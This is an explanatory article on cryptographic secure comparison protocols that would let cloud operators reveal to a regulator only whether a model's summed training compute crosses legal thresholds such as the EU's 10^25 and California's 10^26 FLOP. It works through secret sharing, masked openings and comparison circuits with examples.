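# Secure comparison protocols that reveal only whether summed AI compute crosses a threshold

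## Why anyone would want one bit instead of a total

A secure comparison protocol lets several parties find out whether a hidden number exceeds a fixed threshold without any of them seeing the number. Cryptographers have studied such protocols since the early 1980s. They could help regulate artificial intelligence (AI), where several laws and bills impose duties on a developer once training a model has used more than a set amount of computation, or "compute". A developer may buy that compute from more than one cloud or data-center company (an "operator"). Each operator knows how much it supplied, but the rule depends on the sum. With a secure comparison, the operators could jointly compute a single threshold bit, 1 if the sum is greater than the threshold and 0 otherwise, and give the regulator only that bit.

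Regulators count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind AI chips perform, and the count is a total over all of training, not a speed.

### Where the lines are, and who does the counting

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and secure it against cyberattack, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a lower, indicative figure of 10^23 FLOP. The Commission uses this figure, along with the ability to generate language, images or video, to judge whether a model counts as general-purpose.

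California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

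The US Congress has not passed a frontier AI bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious ones in early December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The July text of one, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), set the compute threshold at 10^26 and let the regulator raise it but not lower it. Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised version. A separate draft by the AI company Anthropic uses 10^25. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained in October that this threshold would eventually cover much smaller startups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He later said 10^25 was about a hundredth of what leading models use (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Senator Warner's bill defines a frontier model by what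 it can do, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. A definition of that kind has no compute threshold for a comparison protocol to test.

Where a rule sets a compute threshold, developers estimate their own compute. The Commission lets a company use any method, provided the company judges the result accurate to within 30%. One common method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of a chip and the average utilisation. Another, for large language models of the usual dense design, multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and then by six. A company whose estimate exceeds 10^25 operations must notify the Commission within two weeks and give the figure to two significant digits. Companies below the threshold don't have to file this notice, but the Commission expects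 them to keep monitoring their compute.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a California law under which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies can check the claims. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends going further, with compulsory independent verification throughout training, development and deployment, but this is still only a recommendation. For now, the hard case is a developer that reports nothing because its own compute estimate fell below the threshold, since outsiders have no figure to compare with that estimate.

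### A sum that no operator can see

Operators could supply part of such a figure. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers already hold billing records and basic technical data about how customers use their hardware. That is probably enough to identify a large training run and measure its compute. However, these measurements only loosely match the legal definitions. The Commission excludes compute spent on model evaluations and failed experiments, which an operator would still bill. A European developer must also notify as soon as it can foresee crossing the threshold, so if operators entered only past usage, the protocol's answer would often come late. Entering reserved capacity as well would help.

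The bigger difficulty is that each operator sees only its own machines. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes how a developer can divide a training run among several providers so that each piece stays under the reporting threshold. A developer may also have ordinary business reasons for using two suppliers. Heim and colleagues mention that Anthropic had ties to both Amazon and Google.

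Suppose operators A, B and C have supplied 41, 36 and 25 units of compute for one model, where a unit is 10^24 FLOP. The threshold T is 100 units, which is California's 10^26 FLOP. No operator has supplied half of that, but the sum S is 102, so the model exceeds the threshold and the correct threshold bit is 1. It would take 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips about 96 days to deliver A's 41 units, assuming each chip peaks at 989 trillion operations a second and averages half of that.

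Under a 10^25 rule, T would be 10, and each of the three operators would see from its own records that the run had crossed the threshold. The developer would have to split a run of this size among at least eleven operators to keep each share at or below the threshold. So the case for pooling figures is strongest when the threshold is high compared with what one operator supplies.

The example is deliberately close to the threshold, closer than the precision of the legal figures justifies. With the Commission's 30% margin, a reported 102 could stand for anything from about 71 to 133. A protocol adds and compares its inputs exactly, but it cannot make them more accurate.

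The simplest solution is for A, B and C to send their figures to one office, which adds them up. Seferis and Fist assume a similar arrangement, in which providers report large workloads to each other or to a central body, with customer identifiers in place of names. If every company trusted that office with its numbers, nobody would need cryptography.

Companies have reasons to keep their compute totals private. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists the leakage of sensitive strategic and commercial information among the risks of governing AI through compute. A total can reveal a model's size, because training compute can be estimated as six times parameters times tokens. A rival who learned that a model took 102 units, and guessed that it had read 36 trillion tokens, could estimate that it had roughly 470 billion parameters, assuming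 the main training run used nearly all the compute. The amounts that make up the total are also sensitive, because they show how a large customer divides its spending among competing providers.

Publishing only the total does not protect each party's figure if the others collude. For example, A, B and C might supply 41, 36 and 25 units of compute, for a total of 102 against a threshold of 100. If A and B share their figures, they can subtract them from the total and get C's 25. With only the threshold bit, they learn that C supplied more than 23 units. That is still a significant leak in this case, but the bit would be the same whether C had supplied 24 units or 60.

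Heim and colleagues named privacy-preserving verification protocols as an open challenge in 2024. Later work on verifying AI rules has mostly relied on hardware and people. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give "fewer than X operations" as an example of a rule that states might want to verify confidentially, and they build their scheme from security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and sources such as whistleblowers. Cryptographers have worked out how to compare hidden numbers, but they did so for other kinds of secrets. A designer who wants a threshold-only check on compute has to combine their protocols with the thresholds and metering from the work on AI verification.

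### Adding numbers that nobody shows

The cryptography goes back to 1982, when the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could learn which of them is richer without either revealing their wealth. Such questions led to the field of secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a result from their combined private inputs without having to hand those inputs to each other. The compute check needs one more step than Yao's comparison of two private numbers, because the number to compare is a sum that nobody holds.

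Most practical systems use secret sharing. The owner of a number splits it into random-looking pieces, called secret shares, and gives each piece to a different server. A server is any party that holds shares and runs the protocol, whether an operator, the regulator or a third party. *Secure multiparty computation (SMPC)*, a guidance page from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, gives an example in which three organisations that spent £10,000, £15,000 and £20,000 compute their average expenditure. The first organisation splits its £10,000 into £5,000, £2,000 and £3,000, keeps one piece and sends out the other two.

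The ICO warns that this is a simplification. If all shares are positive, anyone holding the £5,000 share knows that the organisation spent at least £5,000. Real protocols avoid this by using arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number, called the modulus, as a clock wraps around at twelve. With a small modulus, such as 256, 255 + 1 is 0 and 200 + 100 is 44.

To share 41, operator A draws two random numbers between 0 and 255, say 200 and 17. The three shares must add up to 41 modulo 256, so the third is 80, since 200 + 17 + 80 = 297 and 297 − 256 = 41. B and C do the same with 36 and 25.

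| | Input | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 41 | 200 | 17 | 80 |
| Operator B | 36 | 95 | 150 | 47 |
| Operator C | 25 | 58 | 230 | 249 |
| Each server's own sum | | 97 | 141 | 120 |

Servers 1 and 2 together hold two of operator A's shares, 200 and 17. They learn nothing about A's input, because each possible input matches exactly one value of the third share, and all of these values are equally likely. Anyone holding all three shares can compute the input.

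Each server now adds up its own column, dropping multiples of 256. Server 1 gets 97, server 2 gets 141 and server 3 gets 120, and 97 + 141 + 120 = 358, which wraps around to 102. The servers now hold shares of S, but none of them knows S. Cryptographers call addition free because the servers can do it without sending each other messages. Subtracting the threshold needs no messages either. If server 1 lowers its share by 100, from 97 to 253 after wrapping, the servers hold shares of S − T, which is 2. Multiplying by a publicly known constant works in the same way.

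### Why comparing takes messages

The servers cannot produce three results that add up to the threshold bit if each works only on its own share. Suppose they could, and server 1's share rose by one while the others stayed the same. S would rise by one, and the output would change by an amount that depends only on server 1's share, because only server 1's calculation is different. A share of 97 fits every possible sum, since the other two shares can be anything. The output would therefore have to change by the same amount whether S went from 50 to 51 or from 100 to 101. But the threshold bit is 0 up to and including 100 and 1 at 101, so it changes only in the second case.

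So the servers have to communicate without showing each other their shares of S. They usually do this with a masked value. Suppose the servers also hold shares of a random number r that none of them knows, say 190. Each server adds its share of r to its share of S and publishes the result. The published numbers add up to 102 + 190, which wraps around to 36. Every server can compute with 36, but none can learn anything about S from it as long as r stays secret. If the servers also have other shared material about r, they can use it to remove the mask without revealing S.

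Multiplying two hidden numbers is the most important operation here, because a comparison is built from logic operations and the AND of two bits is their product. Suppose the servers hold shares of 6 and 7 and want shares of the product. Someone has already given them shares of two random numbers and of their product, for example 10, 3 and 30. The servers publish the differences 6 − 10 = −4 and 7 − 3 = 4, which reveal nothing about 6 and 7 because 10 and 3 are secret and random. The product is then 30 + (−4 × 3) + (4 × 10) + (−4 × 4) = 42. The −4 and 4 are public, while 30, 3 and 10 exist only as shares, so every step is an addition or a multiplication by a known constant, which each server can do alone. Each multiplication needs new random numbers, because if the servers reused the 10 to hide another number, the published values would reveal the difference between the two secrets.

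The servers can send the two differences at the same time, so this multiplication takes one round, meaning an exchange in which no server has to wait for another's message before sending its own. Each round adds the delay of a trip across the network, however fast the computers are, and a comparison may contain long chains of multiplications, each of which needs the result of the one before.

The servers can prepare well before the calculation. In the offline phase, before anyone knows the inputs, they obtain matched random data. In the online phase, the operators share their figures and the servers use up that data. A supplier called the dealer can provide the data, or the servers can produce it among themselves, which takes more work. The danger with a dealer is that it could reveal the masks. In the example, a server that learned from the dealer that the mask was 10, and then saw −4 published,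 would know that the secret was 6. A regulator is an awkward choice of dealer because it would know all the masks and has an obvious interest in the total.

### Whom the parties have to trust

Protocol designers specify what sort of attacker they mean to resist. A semi-honest attacker follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. A malicious attacker may also break the rules. In the example, a malicious server 2 could lower its column sum from 141 to 131, making S 92 and the threshold bit 0. The change would not look odd, because 131 is as plausible a random share as 141. Protocols that withstand malicious servers need extra checks, and the ICO notes that stronger threat models generally take more computing resources.

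Collusion is a separate risk. With additive shares like those above, an attacker needs all the servers to reconstruct a secret, while other sharing schemes allow a smaller group to do it. The ICO advises organisations to decide how many shares should be enough and to take particular care when several parties use the same underlying infrastructure. The point about infrastructure is especially relevant here because the parties are cloud companies. If operator C ran its server on machines rented from operator A, two of the three shares might be in A's buildings.

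Even a perfect protocol computes on whatever the operators enter. An operator who wants to keep a large customer happy could enter 20 instead of 41, which would make the sum 81 and the threshold bit 0, with every share correctly formed. The ICO notes that a party can follow the protocol and still supply false data. An auditor can check such an entry against billing records, which is one reason to take the inputs from systems that already exist for other purposes.

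Compute from outside the group is harder to catch. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking declared AI compute from searching for undeclared compute, such as a hidden data center, and a secure comparison does not help with the search. A fourth operator that never joined would be missing from the sum. A developer that trains partly in its own data centers would also have to take part as an operator, alongside its suppliers, for that compute to be counted.

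## Stating the question the protocol will answer

Before any cryptography starts, the designer has to decide what the operators add up, how they count it, what the comparison tests and who learns the result. A bad choice can make the check fail, and nobody is likely to notice it later, because the regulator receives only one bit and never sees a total that might look odd.

### What goes into the sum

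The EU and California both count compute by model, but cloud operators bill by customer. If 5 of operator B's 36 units went to a different model, the total for the model being measured is 97 instead of 102, and the correct threshold bit is 0. B can separate the two models' compute only if the developer labels its jobs, and the developer has a stake in how it labels them. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a developer could present the parts of one large training run as several unrelated runs.

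Adding up everything a customer uses removes the need for labels, but the total then includes compute that serves the customer's own users. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) starts from a company's total use and proposes a different kind of rule, which limits how much compute goes to making AI more capable. A company would log all its chip-hours over a period such as two weeks, convert them to a common unit such as Nvidia H100-hours, and sort the workloads by purpose. A comparison protocol could test such a figure against a cap, though every new period would release another bit. The figure could not be used to test the EU or California threshold, because those laws count operations per model.

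Counting by model still leaves open which compute counts as training. The European Commission includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even for discarded samples, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. It excludes the compute used to train reward models, which score outputs during training, and the compute used to train a "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that distillation can add more capability per operation than ordinary training. A model could therefore stay under the threshold even if much of its capability came from a parent model far above it.

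The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from an industry body, would leave out discarded branches of a model and allow approximations that change the total by less than 5%. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) instead starts from the principle that developers should count all the compute a project uses. The protocol's designer doesn't have to settle this disagreement, but the operators need one written rule for which compute to count.

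### Counting operations the same way everywhere

Once the operators agree on which work counts, they still have to convert it into a number of operations. AI chips usually perform a multiplication and an addition in a single instruction. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, some measuring tools count that pair as one operation, while chip specifications usually count two. If B used a tool that counts the pair as one, it would enter 18 units instead of 36.

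Recomputation causes a similar gap. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and compute them again when needed. The training runs in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used about 8.32 operations per parameter per token, against 6 in the standard formula, mainly for this reason. Both the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum exclude recomputation, but an operator that measures its chips' activity would include it. If recomputation explained the whole difference between 8.32 and 6, then 102 measured units would be about 74 under the Commission's rule.

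The number format also affects the total. An H100's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers assumed earlier, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The example assumed that A's chips ran at half of the 16-bit peak, which gave 41 units. If the job had used 8-bit numbers at half of that format's peak, the same chips would have delivered 82 units over the same 96 days.

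| What the operators do | A | B | C | Sum | Threshold bit (T = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the original example | 41 | 36 | 25 | 102 | 1 |
| B counts a multiply-add as one operation | 41 | 18 | 25 | 84 | 0 |
| All three leave out recomputation | 30 | 26 | 18 | 74 | 0 |
| A corrects for 8-bit numbers | 82 | 36 | 25 | 143 | 1 |
| Each adds the earlier operators' work to its own | 41 | 77 | 102 | 220 | 1 |

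The last row shows double counting. Suppose A trains the model first and passes it to B with a running total of 41, B passes it to C with a total of 77, and each operator enters the total it has reached. The bit is still right in this case, so nobody would notice. But a developer that had used 25, 20 and 15 units would get a sum of 130 instead of 60, and a false 1. Petrie and Aarne give a two-chip example in which 3,000 operations are counted as 5,000 because a result travels back to the chip that started it. They fix this with a log that has a separate entry for each chip, so that a chip can update another's count without adding it twice.

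The remedy is simpler for operators, since each enters only the operations its own machines performed. But the Commission also counts the compute behind any existing weights (the learned parameters of an earlier model) that a developer builds into a new model, and no party is the obvious one to enter it. Someone must enter that figure exactly once, and the developer is the natural choice because it is a party to the protocol.

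Formulas can also be wrong. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, compared the figures that training software reported with readings from counters on Nvidia's chips. For one job on 288 chips, the software reported 54% of peak speed, while the counters showed 26%. The software had assumed that parts of the model worked on vectors of 2,048 numbers when they worked on 512, which inflated its operation count about threefold. The corrected formula gave 18%, still below the counters. Some gap is normal, because the counters register all the matrix work a chip does, including the padding it adds when a matrix doesn't fit its fixed block size. In large, well-aligned multiplications, the padding averaged 2–3%.

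The counters show how busy a chip was, but not which number format it used, so an operator relying on them would still need the format from the developer. Sensors that need less cooperation are less exact. In *FLOP Around and Find Out*, an estimator that used power draw and data traffic on two older Nvidia chips had a median error of 10.4% on ordinary workloads. An error of that size would put the example's 102 anywhere from about 91 to 113.

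Better meters are not ready yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates provider billing records as usable today but on-chip compute metering as "requires R&D". Ansari describes three designs: small security blocks spread across the chip, a separate monitoring processor beside the chip in a tamper-proof case, and, the cheapest, an adaptation of the counters that chips already have. Ansari considers the adapted counters the weakest against a cheating owner, because chip makers built them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment.

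For now the inputs will come mostly from the Commission's formula based on chip use, which still leaves room for judgement. The developer in *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of language models, applied the formula and added a separate block for 32 chips that only scored the model's answers during reinforcement learning. The Commission exempts the training of reward models but does not list running them as exempt, so including these chips looks right. An operator that did not know what the chips were for could not have made that choice.

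### "Greater than", "at least" and who learns the answer

Both laws apply when compute is *greater than* the threshold, so with a threshold of 100 units, a total of exactly 100 gives 0. A test for "at least 100" would give 1, as would a test for whether the developer could not truthfully say it used less than 100. If totals are whole numbers, the designer can switch between the two tests by changing T, since "at least 100" is the same as "greater than 99".

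The threshold T is public in both laws, and a public T is the better default. A regulator might want a secret, lower threshold to identify developers close to the legal one. The servers could hold shares of a secret T and subtract it as easily as a public one, but a regulator who could change T for each check could use repeated checks to narrow down the total. The operators would need proof that T had stayed the same.

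The regulator has to receive the bit. The developer can receive it too without any loss of privacy, since it knows its own total. The operators don't need it, and withholding it stops A and B from using it to infer anything about C, at least until the regulator acts on it publicly. An invitation to take part can also leak information, because A can infer from it that its customer may be buying from B and C as well. If every registered operator takes part in every check, and those with nothing to report enter 0, the invitation reveals nothing about any one customer.

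### The ideal functionality

Cryptographers write down such decisions as an "ideal functionality", a description of what a perfectly trusted party would compute and whom it would tell. For the compute check, it could read as follows.

1. Everyone knows the list of n operators, the threshold T and the largest permitted input M.
2. Each operator privately sends the trusted party a whole number between 0 and M.
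3. If a number is missing or outside that range, the trusted party tells everyone that the check has failed, and stops.
4. Otherwise it adds the numbers to get S, sends the regulator 1 if S is greater than T and 0 if not, and sends the operators nothing.

No such trusted party exists, so the protocol has to replace it. A protocol is secure if an attacker who controls some of the participants can learn or cause only what the attacker could if the trusted party existed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the trusted party's role to tamper-proof processors on AI chips, which would combine their records into a claim such as "less than X total FLOP" without revealing the total.

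The description also shows which problems no protocol will solve. An operator can still enter a false figure, because the trusted party would accept any number from 0 to M. A and B can still narrow down C's figure if the regulator tells them the bit. Any operator can make the check fail by staying silent, so the rules around the protocol have to treat a failed check as unresolved rather than as a 0.

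### Units and rounding

The protocol works on whole numbers, so each operator divides its FLOP count by an agreed unit and rounds to the nearest whole number. Rounding shifts each input by at most half a unit, so it can shift the sum of n operators' inputs by at most n/2 units. With three operators and units of 10^24 FLOP, that is 1.5 units. If each operator supplied 33.4 units, the true total is 100.2, above the threshold of 100, but each enters 33 and the sum is 99. If they supplied 33.6, 33.6 and 32.6 units, the true total is 99.8, below the threshold, but they enter 34, 34 and 33, and the sum is 101.

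If the operators always round up, the sum is never below the true total and exceeds it by less than n units. Rounding then cannot make a developer above the threshold appear to be below it, though a developer just below might get a false 1.

A smaller unit makes the rounding error negligible. In units of 10^21 FLOP, California's threshold is 100,000, and twenty operators rounding to the nearest unit can shift the total by at most ten units, or 0.01% of the threshold. For the Commission's 10^23 figure for general-purpose models, T would be only 100 units, and three operators could shift the total by up to 1.5% of T, which is still small beside the 30% margin that the Commission allows.

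### Comparison as a sign test

The shares in the earlier example wrapped around at 256, which is 2^8. In general the modulus is 2^k, where k is the number of binary digits, or bits, in each share. Let D = T − S, wrapped around at 2^k. If S is at most T, D is a small number. If S is greater than T, the difference is negative and wraps around to a number near the top of the range. The leading binary digit, or top bit, is 1 for numbers in the upper half of the range and 0 for the rest, so the top bit of D is the threshold bit.

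With k = 8, T = 100 and S = 102, the difference D = T − S is −2, which wraps around to 254, or 11111110 in binary. The top bit is 1, which correctly shows that S is greater than T. If S were exactly 100, D and its top bit would both be 0, which is also correct because S would not be greater than T. As before, the servers can subtract without sending messages. Their shares of S were 97, 141 and 120. Each server subtracts its share from 256, which gives 159, 115 and 136, and server 1 then adds the threshold of 100 to get 259, or 3 after wrapping. The new shares, 3, 115 and 136, add up to 254.

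The trick works only if the difference fits the range, so T must be smaller than 2^(k−1), which is 128 here, and S can exceed T by at most 128. If C had supplied 160 units instead of 25, S would be 237 and D would be −137, which wraps around to 119, or 01110111. The top bit is 0, so a developer at more than twice the threshold would pass the check. With these settings, every total from 229 to 356 gives the wrong answer.

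A dishonest operator could also wrap the sum on purpose. If C entered 226, which stands for −30 in this arithmetic, the sum would wrap around to 47 and the bit would be 0. The limit M in the ideal functionality prevents both problems, because with three operators and M = 76 the sum can't exceed 228. The real protocol must enforce this limit on hidden inputs.

A real check could use units of 10^21 FLOP and k = 32. The sign test then holds for any total up to about 2 × 10^30 FLOP, more than 20,000 times California's threshold. Twenty operators could each enter up to about 10^29 FLOP, a thousand times the threshold, without causing a wrong answer. Ordinary processors also handle 32-bit numbers directly and wrap around at 2^32 automatically. In the example, the inputs become 41,000, 36,000 and 25,000, and D is −2,000. This wraps around to 4,294,965,296, which is in the upper half of the range.

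The servers now hold shares of D, and the answer is its leading digit, which no server can read from its own share.

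## Comparing by working on the binary digits of the sum

If the servers combined their shares of D, they could read its leading digit, but they would also learn the total. The oldest way to avoid this is bit decomposition, which turns shares of a number into shares of each of its binary digits. The compute check needs only the leading digit, and newer protocols compute only that one. The servers add a random number to D, reveal the result, and then correct for the random number, which stays hidden.

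### Opening the number behind a mask

In the offline phase the servers obtain a random number r between 0 and 255 that none of them knows. They hold shares of r itself and shares of each of its eight binary digits. Suppose r is 77, or 01001101 in binary, and the shares of r are 150, 60 and 123. The online phase has four steps.

1. Each server adds its share of r to its share of D and sends the result to the other servers. The shares of D were 3, 115 and 136, so the servers send 153, 175 and 3. These add up to c = 75 after wrapping, which is 254 + 77 − 256.
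2. Each server splits c into its top digit, which is 0, and its low part, the other seven digits, which make 75.
3. The servers compute shares of a bit called the borrow. It is 1 if the low part of c is less than the low part of r, and 0 otherwise. Here 75 is less than 77, so the borrow is 1.
4. The top digit of D is the top digit of c XOR the top digit of r XOR the borrow, where the XOR of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. In the example, 0 XOR 0 XOR 1 = 1. The servers compute shares of this bit and send them to the regulator, who combines them.

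The formula is ordinary column subtraction. Since c = D + r, D is c − r, and its top digit is c's top digit minus r's top digit minus any borrow from the lower columns. In a single binary column, subtraction and XOR give the same digit. The result doesn't depend on r. If r had been 200, c would be 198, and both top digits would be 1. The low parts would be 70 and 72, so subtracting them would require a borrow, and the result would again be 1 XOR 1 XOR 1 = 1.

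With eight digits each, D and r have only 65,536 combinations, so a designer can test a formula like this on all of them. This is worth doing because published formulas can be wrong. For example, *Efficient Multi-Party Secure Comparison over Different Domains with Preprocessing Assistance* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) analyses an incorrect top-digit construction from earlier work.

Every server sees c, so c must not carry any information about the total. The table shows the r that each of several possible totals would require when c is 75.

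| Total S | D = T − S, wrapped | r that gives c = 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 231 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 100 | 0 | 75 |
| 102 | 254 | 77 |
| 228 | 128 | 203 |

As with secret shares, each possible total gives c = 75 for exactly one value of r. All values of r are equally likely, so the servers had the same chance of seeing 75 whatever the total was. The three numbers they sent to compute c also reveal nothing about the total, because each server's random share of r hides its share of D.

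As with multiplication, each mask can safely be used only once. If the servers reused r = 77 at the next check, the change in c would reveal how much compute the developer had added.

Multiplying S − T by a random number is not a safe substitute for adding a random number to it, because the product can reveal more than the sign. If the servers multiplied S − T by a secret positive number and opened the product, its sign would give the answer in one round. But if S − T is 2 and the multiplier is 35, the opened number is 70, and the excess must be one of the eight divisors of 70. *More efficient comparison protocols for MPC*, a 2023 survey by Malten, Ugurbil and de Vega, examines a published protocol of this type that also subtracts a second random number. It concludes that the subtraction hides almost nothing, because the second number has to stay small to keep the sign right.

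### Computing the borrow

Most of the work is in step 3, where the servers must compare 75, which they all know, with the low part of r, which they hold only as shares of its digits.

For each place, they first need one flag for whether r's digit is larger than c's and another for whether the two digits are equal. They can compute both without exchanging messages because c is public. Where c's digit is 0, the "larger" flag is r's digit and the "equal" flag is 1 minus r's digit. Where c's digit is 1, the "larger" flag is 0 and the "equal" flag is r's digit.

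They then work upwards from the lowest place. At each place, the new borrow is the "larger" flag plus the "equal" flag times the borrow from below. If the digits differ, the new borrow is therefore the "larger" flag, and if they are equal, it is the borrow from below.

| Place | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit of c (public) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Digit of r | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
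| r's digit is larger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Digits are equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Borrow up to this place | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The servers know only the row for c. Everything below it exists only as shares.

This chain does one multiplication for each place after the first, in sequence, so seven places take six rounds and 32 places would take 31.

A tree is much faster than the chain, though it uses more multiplications. The servers merge neighbouring places into blocks, and each block has the same two flags as a single place. A merged block's "larger" flag is the upper half's "larger" flag plus the product of the upper half's "equal" flag and the lower half's "larger" flag. Its "equal" flag is the product of the two "equal" flags. All the merges at one level can run at the same time, so seven places shrink to four blocks, then two, then one, in three rounds.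 *Practical and Secure Solutions* (Garay, Schoenmakers and Villegas, 2007) gives a circuit of this kind. For 32 places it takes five rounds and 57 multiplications, by Malten and colleagues' formula.

The servers can save another round by starting with blocks of two places. To compare a pair of c's digits with a pair of r's digits, they need the product of r's two digits, which they can prepare offline because it doesn't depend on the inputs. Malten and colleagues found the idea in a 2009 paper and thought the field had since forgotten it. Their version compares 32 places in four rounds with about 30 online multiplications. Some of the saving comes from skipping work that c makes unnecessary. For example, if a pair of c's digits is 11, no pair of r's digits can be larger. Skipping this work reveals nothing because c is public.

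The tree gives only the borrow into the top place. To get all of D's digits, the servers would need the borrow into every place, which takes more work. In *Multiparty Computation for Interval, Equality, and Comparison without Bit-Decomposition Protocol* (2007), Nishide and Ohta estimated the work for both tasks using the practical circuits of the time. For 32 digits, adding a known number to a shared one digit by digit took 9 rounds and 114 multiplications, while comparing them took 7 rounds and 63 multiplications.

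### How the rounds came down

The first protocols did the full decomposition into binary digits. In 2006 Ivan Damgård and colleagues showed how to do this in a number of rounds that doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. They worked in a prime field, meaning modulo a prime p. After opening a masked number, the servers added the digits of the mask r back to it, tested whether the result had reached p, and subtracted p if it had. Nishide and Ohta later recalculated that one decomposition took 38 rounds, 26 of them for the two digit-by-digit additions. Comparing two hidden numbers took 44 rounds and, for 32-digit numbers, about 36,600 multiplications.

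Nishide and Ohta removed the decomposition. Modulo a prime p, the top digit no longer marks the upper half of the range, because p is not a power of two. They instead found which half a number is in from the last digit of its double. If the number is below p/2, its double doesn't wrap and is even. If the number is above p/2, its double wraps once, which subtracts the odd number p and makes the result odd.

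Take p = 257 and D = −2, which wraps to 255. Doubling gives 510, which wraps to 253. Because 253 is odd, D is in the upper half and therefore negative. The servers compute the last binary digit of 253 with a masked opening. With the mask r = 77, they open c = 253 + 77 = 330, which wraps to 73. The sum wraps exactly when c is less than r, and wrapping flips the last digit. The hidden digit is therefore c's last digit XOR r's last digit XOR the bit for "c is less than r", which gives 1 XOR 1 XOR 1 = 1.

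To compare two arbitrary hidden numbers a and b, Nishide and Ohta ran this half-range test on a, on b and on a − b. This took 15 rounds and 279ℓ + 5 multiplications, where ℓ is the number of binary digits in p. For 32 digits, that is 8,933 multiplications. The compute check is easier because the limit M on each input keeps S − T within a known range. In *Towards Secure Virtual Elections*, Tassa and Dery (2024) faced the same problem in checking whether one candidate had beaten another without revealing the margin. They showed that a single test, which takes 13 rounds and 93ℓ + 1 multiplications, is enough if p is more than twice the largest possible margin. In the running example the margin can't exceed 128, so p = 257 just satisfies the condition.

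Making r takes 76ℓ of the 93ℓ + 1 multiplications, and the servers can do all of it offline. They create each random binary digit by sharing a random number and opening its square. Modulo 11, for example, both 3 and 8 have the square 9, so if the servers open a 9, they know that the hidden number is 3 or 8, but not which. They divide their shares by 3 to get shares of 1 or −1, then add 1 and halve to get shares of 1 or 0. They have to throw away any r that comes out at p or above, so Nishide and Ohta's count allows for four attempts.

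Reistad's *Multiparty Comparison* (2009) gives a faster way to test whether c is less than r. For each place where r has a 1 and c has a 0, the servers count the higher places at which c and r differ, raise 2 to that number, and add up the results. The sum is odd exactly when c is less than r. With c = 75 and r = 77, only the 4s place qualifies, and no higher place differs, so the sum is 2^0 = 1. If r were 69, again only the 4s place would qualify, but c and r would also differ at the 8s place, so the sum would be 2^1 = 2, which is even. The servers then read the sum's last digit with a second masked opening. For inputs below a quarter of p, and a p just below a power of two, Reistad counts 7.5ℓ + 11 multiplications, or 251 for 32 digits. By the same method of counting, Nishide and Ohta's test takes 1,573. The designer of a compute check chooses p and limits the inputs, so Reistad's count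 applies.

### Spare digits

Several people building working systems had saved effort another way, by assuming that the secret numbers were small compared with p, as Nishide and Ohta noted in 2007. One of those systems was for auctions. In 2008, a secure computation set the price in an auction among 1,229 Danish beet farmers by comparing their secret bids. According to Malten and colleagues, this was the first large-scale use of the technology.

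In *Improved primitives for secure multiparty integer computation* (2010), Catrina and de Hoogh wanted to speed up comparison and truncation (dropping a number's lowest digits), which they called the main bottlenecks in complex applications. They assumed that p is much larger than any value the servers will handle, which lets the servers draw r from a range far wider than the hidden number and never have to deal with a wrap.

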